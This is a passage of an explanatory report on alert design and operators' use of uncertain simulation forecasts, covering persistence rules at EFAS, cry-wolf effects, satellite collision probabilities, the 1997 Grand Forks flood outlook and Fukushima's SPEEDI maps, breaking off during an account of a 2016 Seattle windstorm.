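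Psychologists often describe such software by its *reliability*, the share of all its judgements that are correct. The detector was 70% reliable with 50 threats and 62% reliable with ten. But with ten threats, a detector that never raised an alert would have been 90% reliable. The barrier alert in the invented case is 95% reliable, although about five in six of its alerts are false. For rare changes, a crew learns more from the share of alerts that are true and the share of changes that the alert misses.

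### Waiting for a second signal

A persistence rule raises an alert only when several successive updates agree. If the crew's software waits for two signals in a row and the updates are independent, it catches 81% of the real changes (0.9 × 0.9) and gives a false alert on 0.25% of quiet updates (0.05 × 0.05). The crew then gets about eight true alerts and two or three false ones, so three quarters of the alerts are true instead of 15%.

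Successive updates are seldom independent, which limits the gain from waiting for two rises in a row before alerting. The gain also depends on what the software compares. If it compares each update with the one before, this rule would usually miss a pump failure, because the failure raises the forecast once and the next comparison shows no further rise. The software has to compare each update with a fixed reference, such as the morning's ensemble.

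Comparing every update with the same reference makes the comparisons depend on each other. If the morning's ensemble came out too low by chance, every later update will look like a rise. When all the ensembles are the same size, successive scores have a correlation of 0.5. A false signal then has a 24% chance of repeating an hour later, compared with 5% if the comparisons were independent.

| Rule | True alerts | False alerts |
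|---|---|---|
| One signal, threshold 1.64 | 9.0 | 50 |
| Two in a row, independent updates | 8.1 | 2.5 |
| Two in a row, shared reference | 8.3 | 12 |
| One signal, threshold 2.25 | 7.5 | 12 |

When every update is compared with the same reference ensemble, waiting for a second signal catches less than one more change per 1,000 updates than a stricter threshold with the same number of false alerts. It also delays each alert by an hour. A reference ensemble with ten times as many runs as each hourly ensemble would help, because it would reduce the correlation between successive comparisons to 0.09.

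Requiring more confirmations does not protect the crew from a lasting fault, such as weed on a tide gauge, because the fault produces the same false rise every hour.

How much the delay matters depends on the deadline. The barrier crew must decide by 16:00. If a change first appears in the 15:00 update, the 16:00 update can confirm it just in time. If it first appears at 16:00, the crew can't wait for another update. Rerunning the latest data with new seeds takes only minutes, but confirming the change with new measurements means waiting for the next update.

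### Other ways to trigger an alert

The table compares persistence with four other rules, using the barrier crew's display of 200 runs.

| Rule | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing a level | Alert above 15% | Switches on and off when the share is near 15% |
| Size of change | Alert after a rise of five points | False alarm rate varies with the share |
| Change relative to noise | Alert when the rise is 1.64 times the typical noise | With very many runs, reacts to trivial rises |
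| Persistence | Alert after two updates in a row above 15% | Delays every alert by one update |
| Separate on and off levels | On above 15%, off below 10% | Stays on after the danger has fallen |

An alert level suits decisions best, because the crew can derive it from the costs of closing and flooding. But if the level is 15% and the true share stays at exactly 15%, almost half of the updates will land above the level by chance, and the alert will switch on or off about every two hours. Separate on and off levels, which engineers call *hysteresis*, prevent this. With the off level at 10% and the true share still at 15%, only about one update in fifty would switch the alert off. The drawback is that if the true share falls to 12%, only about one update in six lands below 10%, so the alert typically stays on for another six hours.

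If an alert triggers at a fixed size of change, its false alarm rate depends on the true share. When nothing has changed and the true share is 50%, noise alone produces a rise of five points or more in about one update in six. At 12% this happens in about 7 updates in 100, and at 2% almost never. A five-point threshold would also miss a rise from 1% to 4%, which matters if closing is worthwhile above 1.5%. Dividing the rise by the expected noise gives the same false alarm rate at every share, but it doesn't show whether the rise matters for the decision.

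Staff can therefore combine rules. For example, when the share crosses 15%, the software could immediately run 1,800 more simulations with the same data and alert the crew only if the share in the larger batch is also above 15%. The crew would wait minutes instead of an hour.

### The European flood system's persistence rule

The European Flood Awareness System (EFAS) feeds several weather forecasts into a model of Europe's rivers and notifies national authorities of floods days ahead. It used a persistence rule for years but has since dropped it.

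The early evidence for requiring a signal to persist was good. *The european flood alert system EFAS* (Bartholmes, Thielen and colleagues, 2009) examined daily forecasts from January 2005 to February 2007. Counting a flood as forecast only if two successive forecasts put the river above a high alert level cut false alerts by up to 70%. Hits fell and misses rose by much less, and the extra misses were insignificant when the rule required more than 15 of the 51 ensemble runs to exceed the level. In the invented barrier case, requiring two signals in a row cut false alerts by 95% if updates are independent and by 76% if they share a reference. The European result is closer to the shared-reference case.

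Successive forecasts were strongly dependent on each other. If at least 20 runs of the previous forecast had exceeded the level, the chance of a hit three days ahead was about 30%, whether the current forecast had one run above the level or 25. Bartholmes and colleagues checked the forecasts against a simulation driven by observed weather, not against river gauge readings, so errors in the river model hardly affected these results.

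The operational rule became stricter than the one tested. An ensemble had to give at least a 30% chance of a flood of the size expected once in five years, in three or more consecutive forecasts, and at least one of two single forecasts also had to predict it (Casado Rodríguez, Carton De Wiart and colleagues, 2023, *A skill assessment of the European Flood Awareness System notifications*). EFAS produces forecasts every 12 hours, so the third arrived a day after the first.

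Casado Rodríguez and colleagues tested whether persistence still improved EFAS notifications after several upgrades to the system, using 1,327 simulated floods from two years at more than 2,300 river stations. Barbieri (2026), in a master's thesis on the notifications, lists the persistence options that EFAS tested: one forecast on its own, two out of two, two out of four, three out of four, and three out of three. Each option was combined with probability thresholds from 5% to 95%.

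The test used a score that combines hits, misses and false alarms. *EFAS skill assessment*, the published notes and code for the test, gives the general formula for the score. With EFAS's setting, the score is 1.64H/(1.64H + 0.64M + F), where H, M and F are the numbers of hits, misses and false alarms. A miss therefore counts only 0.64 times as much as a false alarm, which seems odd for a flood warning. The reasons are that the designers feared false alarms would undermine trust, and that EFAS complements national forecasts instead of replacing them.

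The rule with the best score came into operation in August 2024. It combines all the weather forecasts into one total probability and gives much more weight to those that have been more accurate in the past. A forecast with twice the average squared error of another gets 1/128 of the weight. According to ECMWF's user guide for the version released in February 2026, the rule requires a total probability of at least 50% for a five-year flood that starts between two and seven days ahead, in a catchment larger than 1,000 square kilometres. Consecutive forecasts do not have to agree. ECMWF also replaced the map's persistence layer with a flood probability layer. The new layer shows the average of the total probabilities from the two latest runs, so the previous forecast still has some influence on the map. A European Environment Agency catalogue page still describes the three-forecast rule.

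Persistence probably lost much of its value because the new rule requires half of a much larger pool in each forecast, whereas the old rule required only 30% of one ensemble. Bartholmes and colleagues had already found that the extra misses from persistence disappeared as the required number of runs rose.

Little evidence shows how well the notifications perform in practice. According to Barbieri, EFAS bulletins report that about 65% of formal notifications matched an observed flood, but partners gave feedback on only 23% of them. Barbieri also reconstructed the new rule for four Dutch river stations from June 2024 to April 2025, using a lower flood level because five-year floods were too rare. The reconstruction caught 13 of 22 cases of high water two days ahead, but only four seven days ahead. About half of its warnings were right at every lead time. These figures are rough because there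 were so few cases, but they agree with Casado Rodríguez's presentation, *EFAS meteorological inputs and flood notifications*, which states that formal notifications are more likely to miss a flood than to raise a false alarm.

Earlier forecasts can be useful without a rule that holds back an alert until the next update. Marchal, Bouttier and Nuissier (2025), in *Is considering (in)consistency between runs so useless for weather forecasting?*, studied a year of French rain forecasts from an ensemble of 17 runs, issued four times a day. For each forecast of heavy rain, they counted how many of the three previous ensembles had also contained at least one run with that much rain. The calibration of the latest probability depended strongly on this count, and a statistical correction that included it made the probabilities more reliable. Software could use such a correction to adjust the displayed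 probability immediately.

### Experiments with imperfect alarms

Operators may respond badly even to a well-designed alert. Chung and Yang cite a common rule of thumb from earlier research that automated aids become useful at a reliability of about 70%, and that less reliable ones make people's overall performance worse. Reliability depends on the base rate as well as the detector, so this threshold is of little use for judging alerts for rare changes.

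Chung and Yang tested detectors with reliabilities from 62% to 70% on 130 people. The participants kept a drifting circle on target with a joystick while deciding whether to look at the photographs, which were on a separate display that took half a second to switch to or from. After each of 100 trials, they rated their trust in the detector. Trust followed the detector's record in one group, swung widely in another, and was very low in a third. Earlier experiments with reliabilities of 70% to 90% had found the same three groups, so trust does not seem to develop differently below 70%.

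Many experiments have found that false alarms do more harm than misses. Researchers distinguish *compliance*, which is responding when an alarm sounds, from *reliance*, which is continuing with other work while it is silent. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) found that false alarms weakened both, whereas misses appeared to weaken only reliance. Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, cites this study and Rice and McCarley (2011) as evidence that false alarms are often worse for performance and trust, but notes that most such experiments used difficult detection tasks. In a 2006 study by Madhavan and colleagues, where both kinds of error were easy to see, false alarms and misses reduced trust by similar amounts.

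Müller also expected the consequences of an error to matter, because an undetected person on a railway track may die, while a false alarm may only delay a train. In three experiments, participants rated simulated software that highlighted people near the tracks. In the first, 33 participants rated 48 sequences of ten images. They were told that the software only had to find people and could not judge danger, but the position of people relative to the tracks still influenced the ratings more than any other factor. A barrier crew might judge its alert system more harshly for one miss on a stormy night than for several on calm nights.

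Responding less often to an alert that gives many false alarms can be sensible. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) had student pilots perform a task similar to flying while an alert warned of nearby aircraft. As the alert became more prone to false alarms, the pilots responded to it less and performed better on the flying task. They had presumably shifted their attention to where it was more useful, though an experiment with simulated aircraft doesn't show how harmful it would be to miss a real collision threat.

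Alerts can also show how likely they are to be true. In *Likelihood Alarm Displays*, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) tested such alerts on people doing a tracking task, using colour or spoken words to show how likely an event was. The alerts could help people divide their attention between tasks and did not necessarily add to their mental load.

The barrier example shows why grading might help. If the software marks alerts with a score above 3.09 as strong, the crew gets about five strong alerts in 1,000 updates, and 81% of them are true. The other 53 alerts are weak, and only 9% of them are true. But about half of the real changes that the alert catches are among the weak ones, so a crew that ignored weak alerts would miss those changes. EFAS uses a simple form of grading. According to ECMWF, it has informal notifications for events that don't meet the formal conditions, and these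 need a total probability of only 40%.

Showing a probability may help more than removing a few false alarms. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had people decide whether to salt roads, using advice from a program that sometimes recommended salt unnecessarily. Slightly lowering the false alarm rate made no significant difference to how often people followed the advice or how good their decisions were. Adding a probability to the forecast improved both. Very high and very low false alarm rates both led to worse decisions. The very low rates probably did so because a program that almost never raises a false alarm also misses more frosts.

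### Alarms in hospitals, security centres and air traffic control

The *cry-wolf effect* is a slower or weaker response to true alerts after many false ones. The clearest evidence comes from hospital records. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) summarises studies in which 85% to 99.4% of clinical alarms were invalid. Nurses in intensive care may face as many as 350 alarms per bed per day, or one every four minutes. The paper also cites Bonafide and colleagues (2015) among the studies showing that this slows the response to true events.

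Computer security centres have a similar problem. The same paper cites a 2023 survey from Vectra AI, a company that sells security software. Teams reported receiving an average of 4,484 alerts a day, and said that they could not deal with 67% of them and that 83% were false. If these figures are accurate, about 760 alerts a day are true, and a team that picked alerts at random would deal with only about 250 of those.

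Air traffic controllers also receive many false alerts, but the best field study found no cry-wolf effect. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, analysed radar tracks around 497 alerts warning controllers that two aircraft might come too close. The alerts came from five American centres, and 47% were false. At centres with more false alerts, controllers did not respond to true ones more slowly or less often, and aircraft did not come too close more often. Controllers often acted before the alert sounded.

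Other estimates of false alerts in air traffic control are higher. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings for en-route traffic were a nuisance. They relied partly on whether and when controllers responded, so their estimate may include true alerts that controllers had learned to ignore. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months at a centre for West African airspace to be false. According to the same paper, controllers may also come to disregard other alarms that share a sound with false alerts.

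The laboratory results therefore agree with the hospital records but not with the study by Wickens and colleagues. One likely reason is that controllers are already watching the aircraft when an alert sounds, so they can check it at a glance and have often seen the problem already. Chung and Yang's participants had to leave one task to check an alert, and a nurse may have to walk to another room. The controllers' false alarm rate of 47% was also far below the hospital rates. Wickens and colleagues compared only five centres, so other differences between the centres could also have hidden a modest effect.

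A barrier crew could work more like the controllers if each alert appeared beside the tide gauge readings, the previous forecast and the expected noise, so that the crew could check it without leaving their stations. This is an inference from the differences between the studies, none of which varied how easily operators could check an alert.

### When ignoring an alert is reasonable

Conklin and colleagues cite research by Alahmadi and colleagues (2022) showing that security analysts learn to ignore whole classes of alerts that harmless local activity explains. Ignoring them can be rational. Suppose one alert in 1,000 of some class is true, a check takes ten minutes, and missing a true alert leads to 40 hours of repairs. Checking an alert then saves 2.4 minutes of repairs on average, so it isn't worth ten minutes. If a miss leads to 4,000 hours of repairs, checking saves four hours on average,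 and ignoring the class is a serious mistake.

An operator has only a record of past alerts, and rarely knows that just one in 1,000 is true. After 300 false alerts in a row, the share of true alerts could still be up to 1%, by the 3/N rule for zero counts. At that rate, checking would save 24 minutes per alert in the case where less time is at stake. The operator would need to see more than 700 false alerts in a row before safely concluding that checking takes more time than it saves.

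The record may also come from conditions unlike the current ones. A crew that learned from calm weeks that 15% of its alerts are true would be wrong to assume the same during a storm, when the share might be 67%. Conklin and colleagues describe a similar danger on submarines, where sailors receive many cybersecurity alerts about harmless faults, some of which they can't fix at sea, and learn to ignore the display. A real intrusion would do the most damage in the same conditions that keep the crew busiest.

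Staff can decide openly which alerts operators don't need to check, instead of leaving that choice to each tired operator. Conklin and colleagues propose software that handles low-risk alerts automatically, records them for audit, and regularly makes operators review a sample. They have not tested whether this improves detection.

Reviewing alerts shows how many were false but not how many changes were missed. Of the 1,000 updates in the invented case, about 940 produce no alert, and only one of these follows a real change. A random sample of 50 silent updates would include it about one time in 19. Staff can estimate the hit rate more efficiently by copying old updates, shifting their inputs by known amounts, and counting how many shifts set off the alert. At a barrier, they could raise the simulated river flow by as much as a failed pump would and count the hours until the software reacts.

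## Simulation results in working control rooms

Operators at work have to follow procedures, watch several things at once and answer to other people afterwards. Laboratory experiments leave most of this out, so researchers have also asked flood forecasters and power engineers how they use uncertain forecasts. Official inquiries into a few events have traced what a simulation produced, who saw it and what they did next.

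### Flood forecasters and early alerts

*The European Flood Alert System and the communication, perception, and use* (2013) examines what national agencies did with early alerts from the system (EFAS). The researchers visited 25 forecasting centres, collected comments at training workshops and interviewed 69 forecasters, civil protection officials and policy makers in 17 countries. Forecasters generally welcomed an alert as a "pre-alert", a prompt to pay attention, but hesitated to act on a probability for a flood that was still days away.

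One difficulty is that a flood agency usually has to make a yes-or-no decision. Suppose its procedure is to issue a warning when the forecast passes 4 metres. With a single forecast of 4.1 metres, it issues the warning. If 18 of 51 runs pass 4 metres, the agency can't apply the procedure until it has chosen what percentage of runs is enough for a warning, which means judging how much worse a missed flood is than a needless warning. The national agency, not EFAS, has to defend that choice, and a forecaster who waits for a firmer forecast avoids making it.

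Forecasters across Europe also had different and sometimes contradictory understandings of the skill and limits of ensembles. Many doubted that people without their training could understand or use such forecasts properly. Forecasters with this doubt may reduce the ensemble to a single figure before passing it on, which gives the officials who receive it no practice in reading ensembles. Users asked for displays resembling a hydrograph, a graph of a river's flow over time, and the designers changed the alerts in response.

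In Britain, forecasters used ensemble forecasts of storm surges in the winter of 2013/14, which included the December surge on the Thames. That might not have been possible if the authorities had not already moved from trying to keep all water out to managing the risk of flooding, and set up a national centre for flood forecasting.

Interviews are good evidence of the reasons forecasters give. With 69 interviews in 17 countries, the hesitation is unlikely to have been limited to one agency. Interviews are weaker evidence of how often forecasters ignored an alert, because people remember striking occasions better than ordinary ones. They also can't show that ignoring the alerts was a mistake, since a forecaster with a good local model and a gauge upstream may have had better information than EFAS provided.

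### Wind forecasts and spare power

Grid operators have to keep supply equal to demand at every moment, and wind farms make that harder because their output changes with the weather. *Towards Improved Understanding of the Applicability of Uncertainty Forecasts* (Bessa, Möhrlen and colleagues, 2017) reviews how electricity companies use uncertain forecasts. Most companies still worked with single-value forecasts, although the best decisions about risk require a range. The review lists lack of understanding as one of the main barriers to using ranges.

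*Use of forecast uncertainties in the power sector* (Möhrlen, Bessa and colleagues, 2016) provides some of the evidence, from interviews with different branches of the industry around the world. Möhrlen (2017) presented interview and questionnaire results at a workshop the following year and reported a considerable lack of knowledge about the available tools. People also had trouble relating existing solutions to their own problems, and some still mistrusted information about uncertainty. Möhrlen works for a company that makes forecasts, and a supplier may put down to ignorance a customer's judgment that the tools bring too little benefit for the trouble. The interviews aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. That would require comparing the costs of similar grids with and without the forecasts.

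*Uncertainty Forecasting*, from ESIG, an association of power system specialists, describes a clear trend towards probabilistic forecasts in systems that get more than about 30% of their yearly energy from weather-dependent sources. Operators of these systems often use the forecasts to set their *reserve*, the generating capacity kept ready to cover a shortfall.

The reserve calculation is simple, which may help explain why it has caught on. Suppose the ensemble for tomorrow afternoon averages 5,000 megawatts of wind power with a spread of 400. If the shortfalls follow a bell curve, a reserve of 2.33 times the spread, or about 930 megawatts, covers 99% of them. If the spread rises to 700, the reserve rises to about 1,630. The computer turns the spread into an amount of reserve to order, so the operator doesn't have to interpret a shaded band or decide what 35% means.

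Sampling noise alone can still change the reserve requirement. With 50 runs, the standard error of a spread is about 10%, which would move the requirement by roughly 90 megawatts either way. An operator who sees it go from 930 to 1,050 megawatts between two updates might look for a change in the weather that hasn't happened. The software can prevent this by holding the reserve order steady until the change exceeds the noise, or by pooling runs from several forecasting centres.

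### Collision warnings for satellites

Like the barrier crew, satellite operators work to a deadline with a probability that keeps changing. Radars and telescopes track satellites and debris. When two objects are due to pass close together, software projects both orbits forward to the moment of closest approach and calculates the probability of a collision. As new tracking data come in, operators receive new messages with updated probabilities, often several times before the encounter.

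According to the European Space Agency's page *Collision Avoidance Challenge*, a typical satellite in low orbit receives hundreds of collision alerts a week. Automatic filtering leaves about two that an analyst has to study in detail. The agency makes a little more than one avoidance manoeuvre per satellite per year, so roughly one in a hundred of the cases that reach an analyst leads to a manoeuvre. In most of the others, the collision probability was worth watching when the alert arrived and later tracking brought it down, so the alert was not an error.

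ESA plans a potential manoeuvre at least two days before the closest approach. Acting early saves fuel, because a small change in speed has more time to take effect. A change of one centimetre per second shifts a satellite about 5 kilometres along its path after two days, but only about 1.3 kilometres after twelve hours. Waiting brings better data, which will probably show that the encounter is harmless. Besides using fuel, a manoeuvre may interrupt the satellite's work and bring it close to another object.

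The software can calculate this without random runs if it assumes that the errors in the predicted positions follow a bell curve. The displayed probability then contains no sampling noise. It changes when the tracking data change, when the model of the orbit changes, or when the software revises its error estimate. A revised error estimate can lower the probability without the situation becoming any safer.

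### How worse data can lower the probability

Suppose the two objects are predicted to miss each other by a distance d, and their radii add up to R. Let σ be the standard deviation of the error in their relative position, and assume it is the same in both directions perpendicular to the line of approach. If R is small compared with σ, the collision probability is approximately R²/(2σ²) × e^(−d²/(2σ²)).

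Take a predicted miss distance of 500 metres and a combined radius of 10 metres.

| Position error σ (metres) | Probability of collision |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 54 million |
| 200 | 1 in 18,000 |
| 350 | 1 in 6,800 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| 5,000 | 1 in 500,000 |

With an error of 100 metres, the debris will almost certainly pass at a safe distance. With an error of 350 metres, it could easily pass through the satellite's position. As the error grows further, the debris could be anywhere in a much larger area, so the chance that it will be at the satellite's position falls. Specialists call this fall *probability dilution*. The probability peaks when the error (σ) equals the miss distance divided by √2, here 354 metres.

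At the flood barrier, a wider spread in the predicted tide raised the probability of a flood, because any tide above the crest causes one. For a collision, greater uncertainty can lower the probability, because the target is small and an object whose position is very uncertain will probably miss it.

Suppose an operator considers a manoeuvre when the collision probability exceeds 1 in 10,000, a common limit. On Tuesday the error is 350 metres and the display shows 1 in 6,800. On Wednesday a solar storm makes the drag of the upper atmosphere harder to predict, the error grows to 1,000 metres, and the display shows 1 in 23,000. The probability is now below the limit, but the predicted miss distance is still 500 metres. The probability can fall in a similar way if the software fits the orbit to the last few days of measurements and the most accurate ones drop out.

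If the error estimate is sound, 1 in 23,000 is the right probability given what the operator knows on Wednesday. It still calls for a different response from an equally low probability based on good data. Suppose another radar pass could cut the error from 1,000 metres to 100. About 29 times in 30, the new probability would be below the limit, usually close to zero. About one time in 30, it would be above the limit, averaging about 1 in 800. These outcomes average to the present 1 in 23,000, as they must if the forecast is sound. An operator who sees only the falling probability would stop preparing to manoeuvre, while one who also sees the error would ask for the radar pass and keep the manoeuvre ready.

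A display could show this by putting the miss distance and its error beside the probability, and by marking any case in which the error has grown past the size at which the probability peaks. In those cases the probability may fall between updates because the data got worse, or rise because the data improved. An alert based only on the probability would stop on Wednesday, when the operator has most to gain from another measurement.

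### The contest to beat the latest value

An analyst who has received five messages about one encounter will be tempted to read a trend in them. In 2019 the European Space Agency tested whether a computer could find a useful trend by releasing messages about real encounters from 2015 to 2019 and inviting teams to predict the final collision risk (Simões, Rebhan and Siminski, 2020). Teams could use only messages sent at least two days before the closest approach, because a decision on a manoeuvre has to rest on those. The organisers warned them not to treat the risk calculated seven days ahead as a good approximation of the final one.

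The simplest possible prediction, repeating the latest value, was hard to beat. *Update on ESA's Space Safety Programme and its Cornerstone on Collision Avoidance* (2020) reports that the mostly automated, off-the-shelf learning methods in the contest did no better than such naive forecasts. However, some improvement on the latest value was possible, so the earlier messages and other details contained a little more information.

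This agrees with the weather archives and with the rule that a sound probability has an expected change of zero. But as in the pump example, the probability usually falls, because most encounters turn out harmless. A program that always predicted a fall could be right about most encounters and wrong about the few dangerous ones.

The contest scored predictions of the final calculated risk, not of actual collisions, which are far too rare to test against. If all the messages about an encounter understated the position error, the latest calculated risk would predict the final one very well, but both would be wrong. The results suggest that operators should give the latest probability more weight than the pattern of earlier ones, but no operators took part, so the contest can't show whether they do.

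### The 49-foot outlook at Grand Forks

In April 1997 the Red River of the North flooded Grand Forks, North Dakota, and East Grand Forks, Minnesota. For weeks the National Weather Service had forecast a crest of 49 feet (14.9 metres), but the river reached 54.35 feet. The service then sent a survey team to find out what had gone wrong.

The outlook came from two runs of a river model, each extending 60 days ahead. According to the National Weather Service's *Forecasting Methodology*, both assumed an ordinary spring thaw. One assumed no further rain or snow. The other assumed the normal amount for the season, which gave 49 feet, and nobody ran a case with more.

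The public therefore saw two numbers, and many people took them as the lowest and highest levels to expect. The higher number was close to a middle value. At East Grand Forks, the river had equalled or exceeded it in 6 of the 12 years with an outlook since 1980. The service had this record but did not include it in the outlook as a probability.

| Date in 1997 | Forecast crest (feet) | Circumstances |
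|---|---|---|
| 28 February | 49 | First numerical outlook, earlier than usual |
| March | 49 | Second outlook, unchanged |
| 5–6 April | 49 | Blizzard; staff keep citing the March figure |
| 14 April | 50 | First operational forecast |
| 18 April, evening | 54 | Last of several increases |
| Actual crest | 54.35 | |

The National Weather Service's *Service Delivery*, another part of the survey, describes how people thought the forecast was firm because it stayed at 49 for six weeks. After the blizzard, many expected it to rise at once, and when it did not, they concluded that the service was confident. In fact, staff were still waiting for data. The storm had cut communications, and aircraft measured the snow between 9 and 12 April. The forecast had not been updated, but the public could not tell this from the figure.

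The predicted crest was also reassuring because it was only 0.2 feet above the record from 1979, a flood the city had survived. Many residents felt ready for a flood of that height. Those who allowed for error expected it to be between 2% and 10% of the predicted crest. The outlook was off by 11%, so even the most cautious of them would have prepared for too little.

The forecast then rose for two different reasons. The blizzard was a real change, since it added water, and the survey team concluded that the river would generally not have passed the outlook levels without it. The later increases, from 50 to 54 feet, came from the simulation. Forecasters had realised that their *rating curve*, which converts a flow of water into a river level, was wrong for such a large flood. They had not raised their estimate of how much water was coming.

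The curve was based on measurements from earlier, smaller floods, and the software had extended it upwards by formula. An analysis after the flood put the resulting error at about 3.8 feet. Around 2 feet came from the river's very gentle slope, which makes the level depend on whether the flow is rising or falling. Bridges added 0.8 feet, the simulation's failure to capture the peak flow added 0.4, and 0.6 remained unexplained. The Army Corps of Engineers had a better curve for the site, drawn up for a project it never built.

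The rise came from a correction to the model, but the levee crews needed to know about it as quickly as any news about the weather.

The forecast rose in steps of half a foot to a foot. The people fighting the flood repeatedly geared up to add "just one more foot" to the emergency levees, until it was too late to move their effort to critical buildings or higher neighbourhoods. If revisions were as likely to go down as up, four increases in a row would happen about one time in sixteen, so the series alone was a hint that the forecasts had been running too low. The service said that it did not raise the forecast in steps on purpose, and the survey team thought a recommendation to avoid doing so would be useless. Giving the crews a range would have helped more than such a rule. The river level that April varied by as much as 6 feet at the same flow of 30,000 cubic feet per second, and telling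 the crews so would have warned them not to build for the exact figure.

An ensemble forecast, which runs the model with many possible kinds of weather, would have solved only part of the problem. The service was testing this method on the Des Moines River but not on the Red River. An ensemble would have shown that the Red River had a roughly even chance of reaching 49 feet and that a wet spring could take it much higher. But every run would have used the same faulty rating curve, so the whole range would have been too low. *Caveant admonitus ("Let the forewarned beware")*, a later review of the warning system, also faults the handling of forecast uncertainty.

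The survey team asked users what they would have liked to see, and the users disagreed. Some wanted a single best estimate, while others wanted a range, a narrow range, or several levels with the probability of each. Some who asked for a range said they would use only its highest value. By 2009 the service had chosen to give probabilities. MPR News' *Forecasters project major Red River flooding* (2009) reports an outlook that gave the river at Fargo a 50% chance of reaching 38.6 feet, based on one model run for each of many past years.

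Inquiries of this kind study failures, which makes the forecasts look worse than they were. The service issued 163 forecasts of record levels on the Red River and its tributaries that spring, and the survey team found serious difficulty at only three places. At the other main points, the crest came within a foot or two of the outlook. The early warnings also helped the Army Corps obtain $8 million for flood defence. Few people remember that the forecasts were too high at two towns downstream, Drayton and Pembina, where forecasters had raised their figures partly in reaction to the trouble at East Grand Forks.

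### Fallout maps that nobody used

After the earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011, three reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant lost their cooling and released radioactive material. Japan's SPEEDI system was built to simulate how the wind would spread such material and what doses people would receive. It needed data on how much the plant was releasing, which should have come from a second system, but the disaster had cut the connection.

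Staff ran SPEEDI anyway, with the plant's release set to one becquerel per hour, a tiny reference amount. The dose at each place is proportional to the release, so a map made this way can show that one village will get four times the dose of another, but not whether either dose is dangerous.

Chino's *Verification! Predicted Information Provided from SPEEDI during the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident* compares SPEEDI's maps with measurements that became available later. From 4 p.m. on 11 March, SPEEDI produced a new map every hour, each covering the following two hours. The nuclear safety agency also asked for forecasts of particular events.

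| Event | Agency had the map by | What monitors recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Release of pressure from Unit 1, 12 March, about 14:30 | 13:42 | High dose rates in the predicted direction at 15:00 |
| Explosion at Unit 1, 12 March, 15:36 | 16:49 | Rise towards Namie at about 17:00 and Minamisoma at 19:00–20:00 |
| Noise of an explosion, 15 March, about 06:00 | 06:51 | Contamination to the north-west that evening, as predicted |

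The hourly maps were early or late by up to about three hours compared with the real plume, and they failed when there was almost no wind. Some forecasts were still early enough to be useful. The 15 March forecast gave most of a day's notice for the area to the north-west. But for Namie on 12 March, the map reached the agency only about ten minutes before the dose rate rose, which was too late to evacuate anyone.

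The government drew circular evacuation zones and widened them from 3 to 10 to 20 kilometres within a day. NAIIC, the Japanese parliament's commission, found that some evacuees unknowingly moved to places with high radiation. The public saw SPEEDI data only on 23 March, and the government took another month to order the evacuation of high-radiation areas inside the 30-kilometre zone. The Japan Times editorial *SPEEDI report deepens suspicions* (2012) criticised a later ministry report that tried to justify withholding the maps.

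The inquiries disagreed about how useful the maps were. The government's Investigation Committee on the Accident at the Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations held in its *Executive Summary of the Interim Report* (2011) that timely maps could have helped towns and residents choose better routes and directions, although the zones might have been the same. The parliamentary commission judged that without figures for the release, SPEEDI was not accurate or reliable enough for drawing zones, and it wanted better radiation monitoring.

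These judgements conflict less than they seem to. A map of relative doses is enough for a family deciding whether to drive north-west or south-west, but an official deciding how far out to evacuate needs to know the actual doses.

The remaining disagreement is about how far to trust the direction shown on the maps. Chino works at the Japan Atomic Energy Agency, whose predecessor developed SPEEDI, and checked the maps knowing when the large releases had happened, which officials did not know at the time. The wind turned several times on 12, 15 and 16 March, so maps made a few hours apart showed different directions, and which one mattered depended on when the next release would come. But the plant's operators chose when to release pressure, and for those releases a map could have guided the timing as well as the route.

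Even one good measurement would have made the maps more useful. If the map shows 2 units at a working monitor and 8 at a village, and the monitor reads 30 microsieverts per hour, the village should be getting about 120. Chino recommends this kind of fitting for the first hours of an accident. But at Fukushima only one of the 24 fixed monitors still worked, and an estimate from a single monitor near the edge of the plume could be badly wrong if the simulated plume were a kilometre off.

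It is clearer why nobody used the maps than whether they would have helped. The Investigation Committee's *Executive Summary of the Final Report* (2012) explains that officials assumed SPEEDI was useless for evacuation without data on the release. A government guideline covered using SPEEDI without such data, but the agencies had never agreed whether it applied to evacuations. They had also not decided who should publish the maps if the local emergency centre failed, which it did. The prime minister's group decided the evacuation zones, and the inquiry found no evidence that anyone from the ministry in charge of SPEEDI was present. Yearly drills had included SPEEDI, but participants found the drills useless when the accident happened.

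One group did use a map. The local centre received a 24-hour forecast at 02:32 on 15 March, and the ministry credits SPEEDI with allowing it to send a monitoring team straight to the contaminated area in the north-west. A map of relative doses suited the team's task because the team needed to know where to measure first.

Withholding the maps also damaged trust for reasons that had little to do with their accuracy. On 23 March experts published a fallout estimate they had worked out backwards from radiation measurements. Many people believed the government had held this better map from the start and hidden it. Labelling each map with its date and the data it used might have prevented some of this mistrust.

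The Investigation Committee was more lenient about another simulation, a worst-case scenario for the accident that the head of the Atomic Energy Commission gave the government on 25 March. The government did not publish it. The committee did not call that wrong, since the scenario was unlikely, but thought the government could have published it with a thorough explanation of the assumptions.

### The storm that passed Seattle by

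Burgeno and Joslyn used the October 2016 windstorm in western Washington as an example of forecasters keeping an old forecast to seem consistent. Burgeno gives no source for that motive, and an account from the same week describes the events differently.

In *A Deeper Look at Saturday's Storm*, Mass (2016), a University of Washington meteorologist who had himself warned of a historic storm, describes how the forecasts changed. On the Tuesday and Wednesday before the storm, successive model runs showed an enormous storm, as deep as the one that devastated the Pacific Northwest on Columbus Day in 1962. The runs agreed with one another, but the storm was still a typhoon far out in the Pacific, and the ensembles showed great uncertainty. On Thursday, almost all the models changed to a smaller and weaker storm. The main remaining question was whether its centre would cross the Washington coast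 or pass further out.

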